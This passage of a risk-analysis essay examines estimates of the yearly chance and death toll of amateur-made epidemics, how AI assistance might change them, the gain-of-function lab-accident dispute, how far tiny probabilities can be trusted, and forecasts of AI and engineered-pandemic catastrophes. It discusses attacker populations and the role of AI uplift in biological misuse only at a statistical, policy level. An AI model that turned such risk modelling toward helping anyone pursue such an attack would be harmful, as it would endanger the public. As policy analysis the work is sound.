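The products in the last row add up to 0.0081 attacks a year, or roughly one every 120 years. Righetti thinks that about one attack in five would cause an epidemic, which makes the yearly chance of an epidemic 0.16%, close to his published figure of 0.15%, or about 1 in 670. He is 90% confident that the true chance lies between 0.02% and 1.4%.

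About three-quarters of the expected attacks come from people with biology doctorates, although they make up less than 0.1% of the people in the table. Righetti thinks they are 200 times as likely as the "others" to be able to do the work, and 30 times as likely to try.

### Where the numbers come from

The evidence is best for the number of people, because the United States publishes good data on who earns which degree, which Righetti could scale up to the world. It is weaker for the share able to do the laboratory work, on which the experts he interviewed disagreed. His answer also depends on how long an attacker would keep trying. Of those willing to put in one month, he estimates that about a third would carry on for three months and only 8% for a year. He based this on past terrorist plots and expert forecasts, then checked it against dieting, New Year's resolutions and gym membership,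 for which there are much better data. Even the well-funded Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gave up on making a biological weapon after several failures and turned to a chemical one.

To estimate the share not stopped, Righetti looked at how often other plots fail. In one study, 26% of lone attackers had told somebody specific details of their plans. In another, 76% had leaked something. He raised his estimate above the general rate of about 20% because anyone who managed the laboratory work would probably be unusually capable and persistent, and so less likely to fail afterwards. Forgetting this adjustment is a common error in models with several steps, and it makes the final probability too low.

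The share of people who would try is the weakest estimate in the model. Righetti judged that about two people in the past 30 years were trained in science and might have pursued an epidemic if they had been able to, which gives about 0.01 attempts per million people a year. When he used Americans who have tried to kill a US president as a comparison instead, he got a rate ten times as high. In a survey, biosecurity experts and forecasters gave answers of up to 100 per million, so high that Righetti suspected some had misread the question. He gave the survey less weight and chose 0.03 per million for science graduates.

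Official records may miss many attempts, because police do not have to report every plot they stop. Public reports of one well-known toxin suggest about one incident every three years in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year set out to use it. The model multiplies its inputs, so if the number of attempts is off by a factor of ten for every type of person, the estimated chance of an epidemic is too.

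The one-in-five chance of an epidemic is the product of three guesses. Righetti gives a 40% chance that at least one known pathogen of this kind could start an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker would pick such a pathogen, and an 80% chance that it would then spread despite countermeasures. Multiplied together, these give 16%, which he rounds up. He withheld much of his reasoning here as too sensitive to publish, so outsiders have to take more of it on trust.

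He based his estimate of the death toll on natural epidemics because their severity has been studied extensively. He puts it at 2.5 million, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million, which is about half the toll of COVID-19.

### Why 0.15% times 2.5 million doesn't give the published toll

Righetti reports about 2,000 deaths a year, with a 90% range of 146 to 35,000. He ran 100,000 simulations, each of which drew a value for every parameter from its range and multiplied the values together. The 2,000 is the median result, so it needn't equal the 3,750 deaths a year you get by multiplying the 0.15% chance by the 2.5 million deaths.

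The 0.15% is also a median, but the 2.5 million is an average. On the log-normal curve that Righetti uses, a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million has a median of about 1 million. The average is higher because a few very large epidemics pull it up. Multiplying the two medians gives 0.15% × 1 million = 1,500 deaths a year, which is near the published 2,000.

Expected harm is an average, so comparing it with that of other disasters requires the average of Righetti's simulations. If his results follow a log-normal curve, that average is roughly 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year, calculated from his 90% range. This is about four times the figure he reports as "expected deaths".

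### What strong help from AI would change

Righetti built the model to find out what AI companies' safety tests imply for the public. In his main scenario, AI would have to raise the share of science graduates who complete the laboratory work in a randomised trial from 1% to 11%, and help them produce attack plans that a panel of security experts rated satisfactory. He then assumes that AI would double the success rate of biologists with doctorates and raise that of the "others" to 1%, and that people without doctorates would be twice as likely to try because they would know that their chances had improved.

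| | Righetti, baseline | Righetti, with AI help | Reviewers, baseline | Reviewers, with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 90% range | 0.02–1.4% | 0.15–13% | 0.01–1% | 0.1–3.3% |
| Deaths per year (median) | 2,000 | 14,000 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| 90% range | 146–35,000 | 1,200–305,000 | 100–68,000 | 550–250,000 |

All of these figures assume that companies and governments take no additional precautions. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack. The share of expected attacks that come from biologists with doctorates falls from about three-quarters to about a fifth, while the share from science graduates rises to about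 60%.

In a more severe scenario, AI or other tools also help people find more dangerous pathogens. Righetti then raises the average death toll to 10 million and gets a 1.3% chance of an epidemic each year, with about 52,000 deaths. Most of the increase in deaths comes from the higher toll, because the chance of an epidemic hardly changes.

The reviewers in the table were six specialists and five *superforecasters*, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Their combined estimates were close to Righetti's at the baseline and lower with AI help. They had read a draft with his reasoning before they gave their own figures, so their estimates are weaker confirmation than independent ones would be. The combined figures also hide disagreement among the reviewers, some of whom gave 90% ranges that did not overlap. The ranges got wider as the questions got closer to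 what we want to know. The top of the reviewers' range was about ten times the bottom for the number of capable people, about 100 times for the chance of an epidemic, and about 1,000 times for deaths.

### Does this reach the break-even?

Another pandemic like COVID-19 has an expected harm of roughly 200,000 to 600,000 deaths a year, using the 1–3% yearly chance from the previous section. Righetti's baseline estimate for a home-made epidemic is far lower, even if we use the average of 8,000 to 9,000 deaths a year instead of his median. With strong AI help, the same rough method gives an average of 60,000 to 80,000 deaths a year, which is still lower. Righetti concludes that the baseline risk is much smaller than other public-health priorities.

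His estimate doesn't settle the invented case B, because under the curve he uses for the death toll, fewer than one epidemic in a million would kill a billion people. He chose the curve so that its upper end would represent epidemics slightly smaller than COVID-19, and he acknowledges that the average depends heavily on how one treats the largest events.

For case B to match another COVID-19, the yearly chance of a home-made epidemic that kills a billion people would have to be 0.02% to 0.06%. If home-made epidemics have a 0.15% yearly chance, between 13% and 40% of them would have to be that severe. If AI raises the chance to 1.05%, the unrounded figure in Righetti's tables, the share falls to between 2% and 6%.

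Natural epidemics give no reason to expect shares that large. Even with the heavy-tailed exponent of 0.5 from the previous section, only about 0.3% of epidemics that pass 10,000 deaths would reach a billion. But the average toll of all epidemics that pass 10,000 would be about 18 million. At that average, home-made epidemics would cause 27,000 expected deaths a year at the baseline and around 190,000 with strong AI help, which is close to the lower estimate for another COVID-19.

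The argument from severity therefore needs a reason to think that home-made epidemics would be much worse than natural ones. Someone who wants to cause deaths might choose a pathogen worse than those that occur naturally. But the forecasters in Righetti's larger survey, especially the subject experts, thought that human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were far less likely than the historical pattern implies. He suggests that such a pathogen may be much harder to make on purpose.

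### Forecasts about AI and evidence from the laboratory

That larger survey comes from a separate 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Without seeing Righetti's estimates, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

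The survey's 0.3% describes a different event from Righetti's baseline, which is half as large. The survey's threshold of 100,000 deaths is ten times his, which should make its figure lower, but it also covers every human cause, including states and laboratory accidents, which should make it higher. The study supports the view that the yearly chance is a fraction of 1% without strong AI help, but it can't confirm Righetti's figure for lone attackers.

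Most of the participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but the institute and the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, this means that the experts' estimate for 2028 should now be 1.5%. The experts also underestimated AI progress, which might be a reason to raise the estimate further.

But the literal reading calls for caution, because the experts might have given a lower figure if they had known how the threshold would be crossed. Someone who expects a breakthrough after 2030, when asked to imagine it by early 2026, may picture AI that has advanced quickly in every respect and can guide a beginner through practical work. That would be more alarming than a model that merely scores well on a written test.

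A randomised trial published in February 2026 gave laboratory tasks to 153 novices and compared those who had AI help with those who did not. The AI group did not do significantly better on the main outcome. Righetti's main scenario depends on a result showing that AI clearly helps non-experts in a laboratory, so the trial is evidence that the models it tested had not brought that scenario about. However, those models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The trial also studied novices, so it doesn't show how much AI helps people with doctorates, who account for most of the baseline risk.

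The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, found in a 2025 report on AI in the life sciences that the AI tools of the time could not design a new virus from scratch. This finding counts mainly against Righetti's more severe scenario, since the attacker in the main scenario uses a known virus. In September 2026, scientists at Imperial College London said that existing viruses are a more likely source of a pandemic. The figures above are consistent with that view. Even with strong AI help, Righetti's estimate is 1% a year for epidemics that may kill only tens of thousands of people, whereas natural pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 have a 1–3% chance each year. These figures don't show which source would kill more people in the worst case.

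The forecasters expected precautions to reduce the risk considerably. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute study put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus in the laboratory. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required makers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. If the experts are right, society could have AI models with these abilities and a risk only slightly above today's, provided that companies and governments adopt the measures and attackers don't find ways around them.

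### A few strong actors or many weak ones?

In Righetti's model, many people have a tiny chance of success and a few have a much better one. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a simple mathematical model in *Who Should We Fear More* to show that whether the many or the few should worry us more depends on how many steps an attacker must complete. They assumed that an actor's power, meaning skill and resources, follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. They also assumed that the chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle, and is close to certain for the strongest.

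A small invented example shows what follows. Suppose a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of passing a step, and 100 strong actors each have a 90% chance. If every one of them tries, the expected numbers of successes are:

| Steps required | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 81 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 |
| 6 | 1 | 53 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 43 |

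Every additional step removes 90% of the remaining weak actors but only 10% of the strong ones. With five or more steps, the culprit is most likely one of the 100 strong actors, even though weak actors outnumber them 10,000 to one. With four or fewer, it is most likely a weak one. Sandberg and Nelson similarly concluded that highly powered actors are the likelier source of a biological catastrophe, but that weaker actors can quickly overtake them as the number of steps falls. If AI makes several steps easy enough that nearly anyone can pass them, the effect is much the same as removing those steps. In Righetti's figures, too, strong AI help moves most of the risk from biologists with doctorates to people with less training.

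The result can change if one step is much harder than the others. Suppose an attack takes two ordinary steps and a third that only one weak actor in 1,000 can pass, while strong actors still have a 90% chance. The weak actors' 10,000 successes shrink to 10, and the strong actors are ahead again with 73. Montague (2023) points out that Sandberg and Nelson said a single very hard step might overturn their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat. He takes their conclusion to be that weak actors are the bulk of the danger, but in their model this holds only when there are few steps. Anyone who uses the model to decide where to put safeguards therefore has to know which step is hardest and whether AI makes that step easier.

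States are the strongest actors, but their pathogens are by definition not home-made. A low estimate for home-made epidemics therefore can't be applied to engineered pathogens as a whole. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of an American defence agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who co-wrote the actor model, complain that work on AI and biology is "overly focused" on the lone virus terrorist, which leaves states and organised groups under-examined. Mauroni quotes them with approval in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

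The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin, writing in CTC Sentinel, also thought the main new dangers were scientists with inside knowledge, groups backed by hostile states, and people who experiment irresponsibly. Righetti's model covers an inside expert who acts alone, but not groups backed by states. The high share he gives to people with doctorates is consistent with Cronin's emphasis on scientists.

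### How the scale of harm affects who would attempt it

Righetti multiplies the chance of an epidemic by a death toll as though the two were independent. But a plan that aims at more harm is less likely to succeed, and it may also attract different people.

Greater severity probably deters most attackers. Righetti reports that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. A likely reason is that a contagious disease would kill people whom the groups considered their own. If a plan that would kill ten times as many people attracts only a tenth as many attackers, and they are equally likely to succeed, the expected harm is the same. Someone who estimates the number of attackers from ordinary terrorism and then assumes a death toll of a billion will overstate the risk.

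Kaufman worries about a different group, people who believe the planet would be better off without humans. They would have no interest in a small attack, because it would cause suffering without bringing their goal any closer. They would become dangerous only once one person or a small group could plausibly kill everyone, so their absence from the record of past attacks is not reassuring. Kaufman accepts that these views are uncommon, but he thinks they are disproportionately common among serious, technically minded people, who would be more capable than the average terrorist.

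Righetti roughly estimated the size of this group. He compared the sizes of online communities devoted to beliefs that might justify an epidemic with those of mainstream movements, and applied the rates at which other extremists turn to violence. His median estimate was that about 330,000 American adults hold such beliefs and that one of them would attempt to cause an epidemic about every ten years, with or without any chance of success. The 90% range ran from one attempt in about 180 years to nearly two a year. He considers the estimate too low overall because it covers only three ideologies, although he warns that many members of such online groups are not serious. The estimate shows that Kaufman's group could be real, but nobody knows its size to within a factor of 100.

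Better odds of success may also attract attackers who care little about the exact toll. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success has less reason to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. In his AI scenario, Righetti therefore doubled the willingness of people without doctorates to try. Without that change, his central values would give a yearly chance of about 0.7% instead of 1.1%, so more than a third of the final figure comes from a guess about motives.

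More extreme assumptions make the interaction stronger. Righetti's median would stay below 10,000 deaths a year if about 10% of science graduates could do the laboratory work and nothing else changed. It would stay below 33,000 if one science graduate in a million were willing to try and ability stayed the same. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000.

Finally, the death toll may depend on the attacker's expertise. Righetti assumes the same range of deaths for every type of attacker, but one of his reviewers expected biologists with doctorates to be able to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as science graduates. If the reviewer is right, AI help for non-experts would cause many more small outbreaks but raise expected deaths by much less than the sevenfold increase in Righetti's model. The exception would be if AI also enabled non-experts to make something as deadly as an expert could.

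## How far can an estimate of a very small probability be trusted?

Righetti's estimate for home-made epidemics multiplies six numbers, several of them guesses, and nobody can check the result against experience because no such epidemic has happened. In a dispute in 2014 and 2015, several scientists used the same method to estimate how often research on dangerous viruses would accidentally start a pandemic. Two of their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million, although both started from the same record of laboratory accidents.

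Scientists do this research to learn how a virus might start spreading between people, and they sometimes create viruses that could cause a pandemic. Professional laboratories produce these engineered pathogens. The US government paused funding for such work in October 2014, and the National Institutes of Health then paid $1.1 million for a study of its risks and benefits, according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

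### Four estimates of the same danger

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause and offered an illustrative calculation. US records showed four accidental infections in high-containment laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years (each is one laboratory working for one year), or roughly 0.2% per laboratory-year. In published models, the chance that such an infection would escape control and spread widely ranged from 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

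To estimate the death toll, they multiplied a world population of 7 billion by the share infected in past pandemics (24% to 38%) and by a fatality rate of 1% to 60%. They report a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, but multiplying their inputs gives 17 million to 1.6 billion. The 2 million looks like a misprint for 20 million, since their figure of 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year is consistent only with the larger number. The ethics review *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes a summary that repeats the 2 million.

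Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, used the same 0.2% but considered a whole research programme. If ten laboratories work for ten years, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. For a worst case, they took an escape rate of 2.4% a year from a government assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory, which raises the chance of at least one escape to 91%. They multiplied this by a 30% chance that an escape would start a pandemic and got 27%. But that calculation allows for only one escape, and at 2.4% a year we should expect two or three. If each has a 30% chance of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic is about 51%.

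Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that won the government contract, used more elaborate methods, combining models of accidents and disease spread with interviews of laboratory staff. Casagrande (2016) led the study, and his summary, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, describes the risk as the chance of an infection outside containment, multiplied by the chance that the outbreak escapes local control and by the consequences if it does. Millett and Snyder-Beattie take from Gryphon's report a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in US research of this kind causes a global pandemic. They double it to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon considered about as serious, and multiply by four because they assume that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year worldwide.

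Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does such research in Rotterdam, objected that historical averages ignore the precautions in his laboratory. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he starts from the same records as Lipsitch and Inglesby but multiplies in a series of safety factors. He concludes that an accidental infection would spread beyond his laboratory less than once in 33 billion years.

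| Estimate | Chance of an infection | Chance that it spreads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 0.2% per laboratory-year | 5–60% | 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year |
| Klotz and Sylvester, worst case | 2.4% per laboratory-year | 30% | 27% for ten laboratories over ten years |
| Gryphon, as cited by Millett and Snyder-Beattie | modelled | modelled | 0.002–0.1% a year for all US research |
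| Fouchier | under 1 in a million a year | 0.00025–0.003% | under 1 in 33 billion a year |

### Where the factor of 40 million comes from

Fouchier's result is for a laboratory with ten workers, so we can compare it directly with Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure for one laboratory-year. Each of his adjustments lowers the chance:

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the chance by about |
|---|---|
| Counting only infections with viruses, and counting workers instead of laboratories | 14 |
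| Sealed equipment, training and similar precautions | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 |
| Drugs given straight after an exposure | 5 |
| Lower infectiousness of vaccinated and treated workers | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| A virus that spreads less well than pandemic ones | 2 |

The first four rows lower the chance of an infection by a factor of about 2,000. The last three lower the chance of spread by a factor of 20,000, so the estimates differ most at this step. Fouchier reasoned, without measuring the effect of quarantine, that a quarantined worker would meet at most one person instead of about 100. The factor of 10 for equipment and training is also an assumption, and he acknowledged that nobody knew its true size.

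Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called both of these factors arbitrary. They thought that vaccination and drugs would make a worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, far short of Fouchier's 100. They also argued that he should not have reduced the 0.2% infection rate to account for vaccines and prompt treatment, because many laboratories already use these measures and the rate reflects them.

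Counting only viruses supports a smaller reduction in the estimated infection rate than Fouchier claimed. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he put the rate below 1 in 2,044 laboratory-years. But Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that, by a standard statistical rule, an event that has not happened in n trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n. At that rate, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Here the rule gives an upper limit of 0.15% per laboratory-year, not far below the original estimate of 0.2%.

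A bigger problem is that Fouchier multiplied the precautions together as though each would fail independently. Quarantine and drug treatment both depend on someone noticing the exposure. Klotz and Sylvester cite a simulation study, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, which put the chance of an escape going undetected at 5% to 15%. Suppose for simplicity that one infection in ten goes unnoticed and so gets neither hundredfold reduction. The two precautions together then lower the chance of spread by a factor of only 10 instead of 10,000, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the unnoticed infections. That raises Fouchier's estimate from 1 in 33 billion to about 1 in 33 million a year.

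Accidents can also happen outside the original laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby describe three incidents in which staff at a US government agency sent out dangerous material that they believed was harmless. The original laboratory's precautions don't protect the people who receive such material.

Fouchier is right that an average over many laboratories may overstate the risk in an unusually careful one. He also notes that laboratory infections have rarely spread to other people, and none of the 11 reported in the United States from 2004 to 2010 did. But none of those 11 involved a virus, so they are weak evidence of how a virus would spread.

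Officials made a similarly large correction for the animal-disease laboratory, cutting the estimated chance of an escape in 50 years from over 70% to 0.11%. A National Research Council committee criticised the new figure for its "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates" and its treatment of dependencies between failures. Outsiders still have trouble checking such work. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, recommends that the health department publish more about how it assesses the risks of this research.

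Gryphon avoided part of the problem by comparing risks. Casagrande explains that the aim was to find out how much riskier altered viruses are than natural ones. If both kinds are handled in the same way, the unknown accident rate cancels out. The unknowns don't cancel in a comparison between a home-made pathogen and another COVID-19, because a natural pandemic has no equivalent of the steps an attacker must complete.

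### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Lipsitch and Inglesby also used a more general argument against Fouchier's figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is the chance of an event *if the reasoning behind it is right*. The event might also happen because the reasoning was wrong, so one has to add the two possibilities:

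chance of the event = (chance if the reasoning is right × chance that it is right) + (chance if the reasoning is wrong × chance that it is wrong)

Suppose a model puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, and in that case the catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The total probability is the sum of two cases. The case where the model is right adds almost exactly one in a billion, and the case where it is wrong adds 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 10 million. The total is therefore about one in 10 million, roughly 100 times the model's estimate, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong.

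A 1 in 1,000 chance of serious error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. The errors above in the death toll and the 27% figure are also of this kind.

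Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of calculation from errors in the model and in the underlying theory. The designers of an American nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years using an incomplete theory, since nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have exposed either mistake.

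Their main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One safety analysis used about 30 steps of reasoning to put the chance of a particular disaster at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, which critics found after the collider had run for five years. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but people can observe only a planet that has survived, so they would see the same evidence even if such disasters were common. The critics corrected for this and still found the risk tiny.

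Physicists have suggested far smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a newer collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No one can realistically be confident enough in a human argument to justify a figure that small.

A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million, and the total in the worked example falls back almost to one in a billion. Estimates that share their data aren't independent in this way. For instance, Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation can't independently confirm Klotz and Sylvester's, because both rely on the same four infections.

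### Is the last number just another guess?

The obvious reply is that nobody knows how likely the catastrophe would be if the model were wrong. The 1 in 10,000 was a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance of the catastrophe if the model is wrong | Total chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

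The reply is right that the formula can't reliably replace the model's figure. But anyone who keeps using one in a billion is also guessing. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, its figure is roughly correct only if the probability of catastrophe in that case is below about one in a million, and that claim needs its own argument.

When an estimate is already close to zero, the true chance can be much higher than the estimate but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary probabilities, an error could just as easily mean that the true chance is lower.

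The formula brings the two sides of the laboratory dispute much closer together. Suppose we are 99% sure of Fouchier's calculation and, if it is wrong, accept Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 0.01%. The total probability is then about one in a million a year, which is 33,000 times Fouchier's estimate and a hundredth of the 0.01% figure. If we instead think the two figures are equally likely to be right, the total is 0.005%, half of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure.

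A small chance that the model is wrong changes a larger estimate proportionally less than a very small one. If Righetti's model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the yearly chance of a home-made epidemic were 10% in that case, his estimate would rise only from 0.15% to 0.16%. But his model is a chain of guesses about attackers, so the chance that it is wrong should be put much higher than 1 in 1,000, and his estimate could be too high as well as too low.

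### Could the true chance be thousands of times smaller?

*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* reports a later estimate by Toby Ord, one of the three who proposed the formula. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the next 100 years at about 3%, 300 times his figure for natural pandemics. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of Ord's critics, argues in his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks* that the true probabilities may be many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) lower. He thinks that people who claim a risk is large have to provide the evidence, and that there is little evidence that an engineered pandemic could end humanity.

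One answer comes from applying the formula. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the true chance is a thousandth of Ord's, or 0.003% a century, and gives Ord's 3% the remaining 10%. Their overall estimate is then about 0.3%, so being mostly persuaded by Thorstad lowers Ord's figure by a factor of ten rather than a thousand. Even someone 99.9% sure of the lower figure should estimate about 0.006%, twice that figure.

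But this answer assumes that Ord's 3% deserves a weight of 10%, which Thorstad's objection gives us reason to doubt. If a claim earned that much weight just because someone made it, anyone could make a risk count as serious by naming a high probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses a version of this worry known as "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny probability of an enormous enough disaster is sufficient to prohibit almost anything.

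Ord and colleagues faced a similar complaint, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can rule out that this would destroy the world. They replied that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems equally likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. Pandemics are different because diseases can certainly kill very large numbers of people. That is a good reason to give some weight to an epidemic that kills a billion people, but a much weaker reason to give weight to extinction, which would also require the disease to reach isolated populations and overcome rare resistance. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against Ord's 3% than against the chance of case B, the home-made pathogen that kills a billion people.

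Some published figures for a billion deaths are very high too. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse* cites a 2008 estimate of a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic kills more than a billion people before 2100. Spread evenly, this is about 0.11% a year, above the 0.02% to 0.06% at which such an event would match another COVID-19. It is also not far below Righetti's 0.15% for a home-made epidemic that kills just 10,000. The 2008 estimate includes pathogens from states and professional laboratories, which might explain part of the difference. But it is a judgement that isn't broken into steps, so we can't tell which step its supporters and Righetti would disagree about.

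*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. This justifies using a rough number when a decision can't wait, but it gives no reason to prefer a high estimate.

### Combining forecasts that disagree

Decision-makers often have several forecasts and need one number. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance per year and another gives it 0.01%. The ordinary average is about 0.5%. The geometric mean, found by multiplying the two and taking the square root, is much lower:

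√(0.01 × 0.0001) = 0.001, or 0.1%

The choice between the average and the geometric mean can change which risk ranks higher. A home-made epidemic that killed a billion people would have the same expected harm as all natural pandemics together if its probability were 0.25% a year. If these were forecasts of such an epidemic, their average would be above that threshold and their geometric mean below it.

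The ordinary average makes sense if one of the two forecasters is right and we can't tell which. It is then the same as Ord and colleagues' formula with equal weights. The geometric mean makes sense if both forecasters have judged the same evidence and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Their errors then tend to cancel, and the best guess is above the lower forecast by the same factor as it is below the higher one. Someone who has heard both forecasts and still thinks the chance could be either 1% or 0.01% should use the ordinary average, because expected harm is an average over everything they consider possible.

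Larger groups have the same difficulty. If nine forecasters say 0.01% and a tenth says 10%, the average is 1%, the geometric mean is 0.02% and the median is 0.01%. The tenth forecaster has raised the average a hundredfold, which is misleading if they were careless but useful if they know something the others don't. The median, which the Forecasting Research Institute used for its biorisk survey, would be the same if the tenth forecaster had said 90%. A single forecast of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts were.

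### A bet that COVID-19 left undecided

In 2017 the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, UnHerd reports. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. "Bioerror" means an accident with the same effect as an attack.

COVID-19 met the numerical condition. WHO estimated 5.3 million direct deaths in 2020, so at least one half of that year had more than 2.6 million. The bet therefore depends on whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident or with natural spread from animals. People who have studied the question disagree, so neither man has clearly won. UnHerd described the bet as unsettled after its deadline had passed. Rees (2021) returned to it in June 2021 in *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, under a subtitle asking whether it was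 time to decide a winner. The science writer Matt Ridley predicted in The Spectator that Rees would probably end up paying, but thought this would be the wrong result.

Even a clear result would have shown little about whose probability was better. One forecaster might have given a man-made disaster a 10% chance over the four years, and another 1%. The first would then have put the chance of no such disaster at 90% and the second at 99%, so its absence would barely favour the second. A confirmed man-made disaster would favour the first by ten to one, but it would not show that 10% was correct, since it would favour a forecast of 50% even more.

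A pandemic of unknown origin is much weaker evidence. If natural pandemics of this size have a 2% chance each year, the first forecaster would have given about a 17% chance of one from either source in those four years, and the second about 9%. COVID-19 was then only about twice as likely under the first forecast as under the second. This assumes that the evidence about its origin fits both explanations equally well.

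For smaller probabilities, waiting for the event is not a practical test. We would need about 2,560 years without the event, with the risk unchanged throughout, to get ten-to-one evidence that its yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk model on smaller, more common disasters instead. For example, Fouchier's calculation implies less than one infection in a million years at his laboratory. A single infection there would be strong evidence against the calculation, even if the worker recovered and nobody else fell ill.

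## How do AI catastrophe scenarios compare with an engineered pathogen?

An AI catastrophe has never happened, and forecasters have no record of accidents to start from, unlike both sides in the dispute about laboratories. Several groups have estimated its probability anyway, often alongside that of an engineered pandemic. The pandemic forecasts cover engineered pathogens from any source, so their figures should be higher than an estimate for home-made pathogens alone.

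### Forecasts from 2008, 2020 and 2022

The 10% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people, cited in the previous section, comes from an informal questionnaire about disasters before 2100, given to participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their median answers.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 3% and the risk from AI at 10%. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* compares the AI figure with newer forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, explained them and tried to change each other's minds.

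| Forecast | Outcome | Engineered pathogen | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | At least 1 million dead before 2100 | 30% | 10% |
| 2008 survey | At least 1 billion dead before 2100 | 10% | 5% |
| 2008 survey | Human extinction before 2100 | 2% | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 3% | 10% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | At least 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 0.8% | 2.1% |
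| 2022 tournament, experts | At least 10% of humanity dead by 2100 | 3% | 12% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| 2022 tournament, experts | Human extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% |

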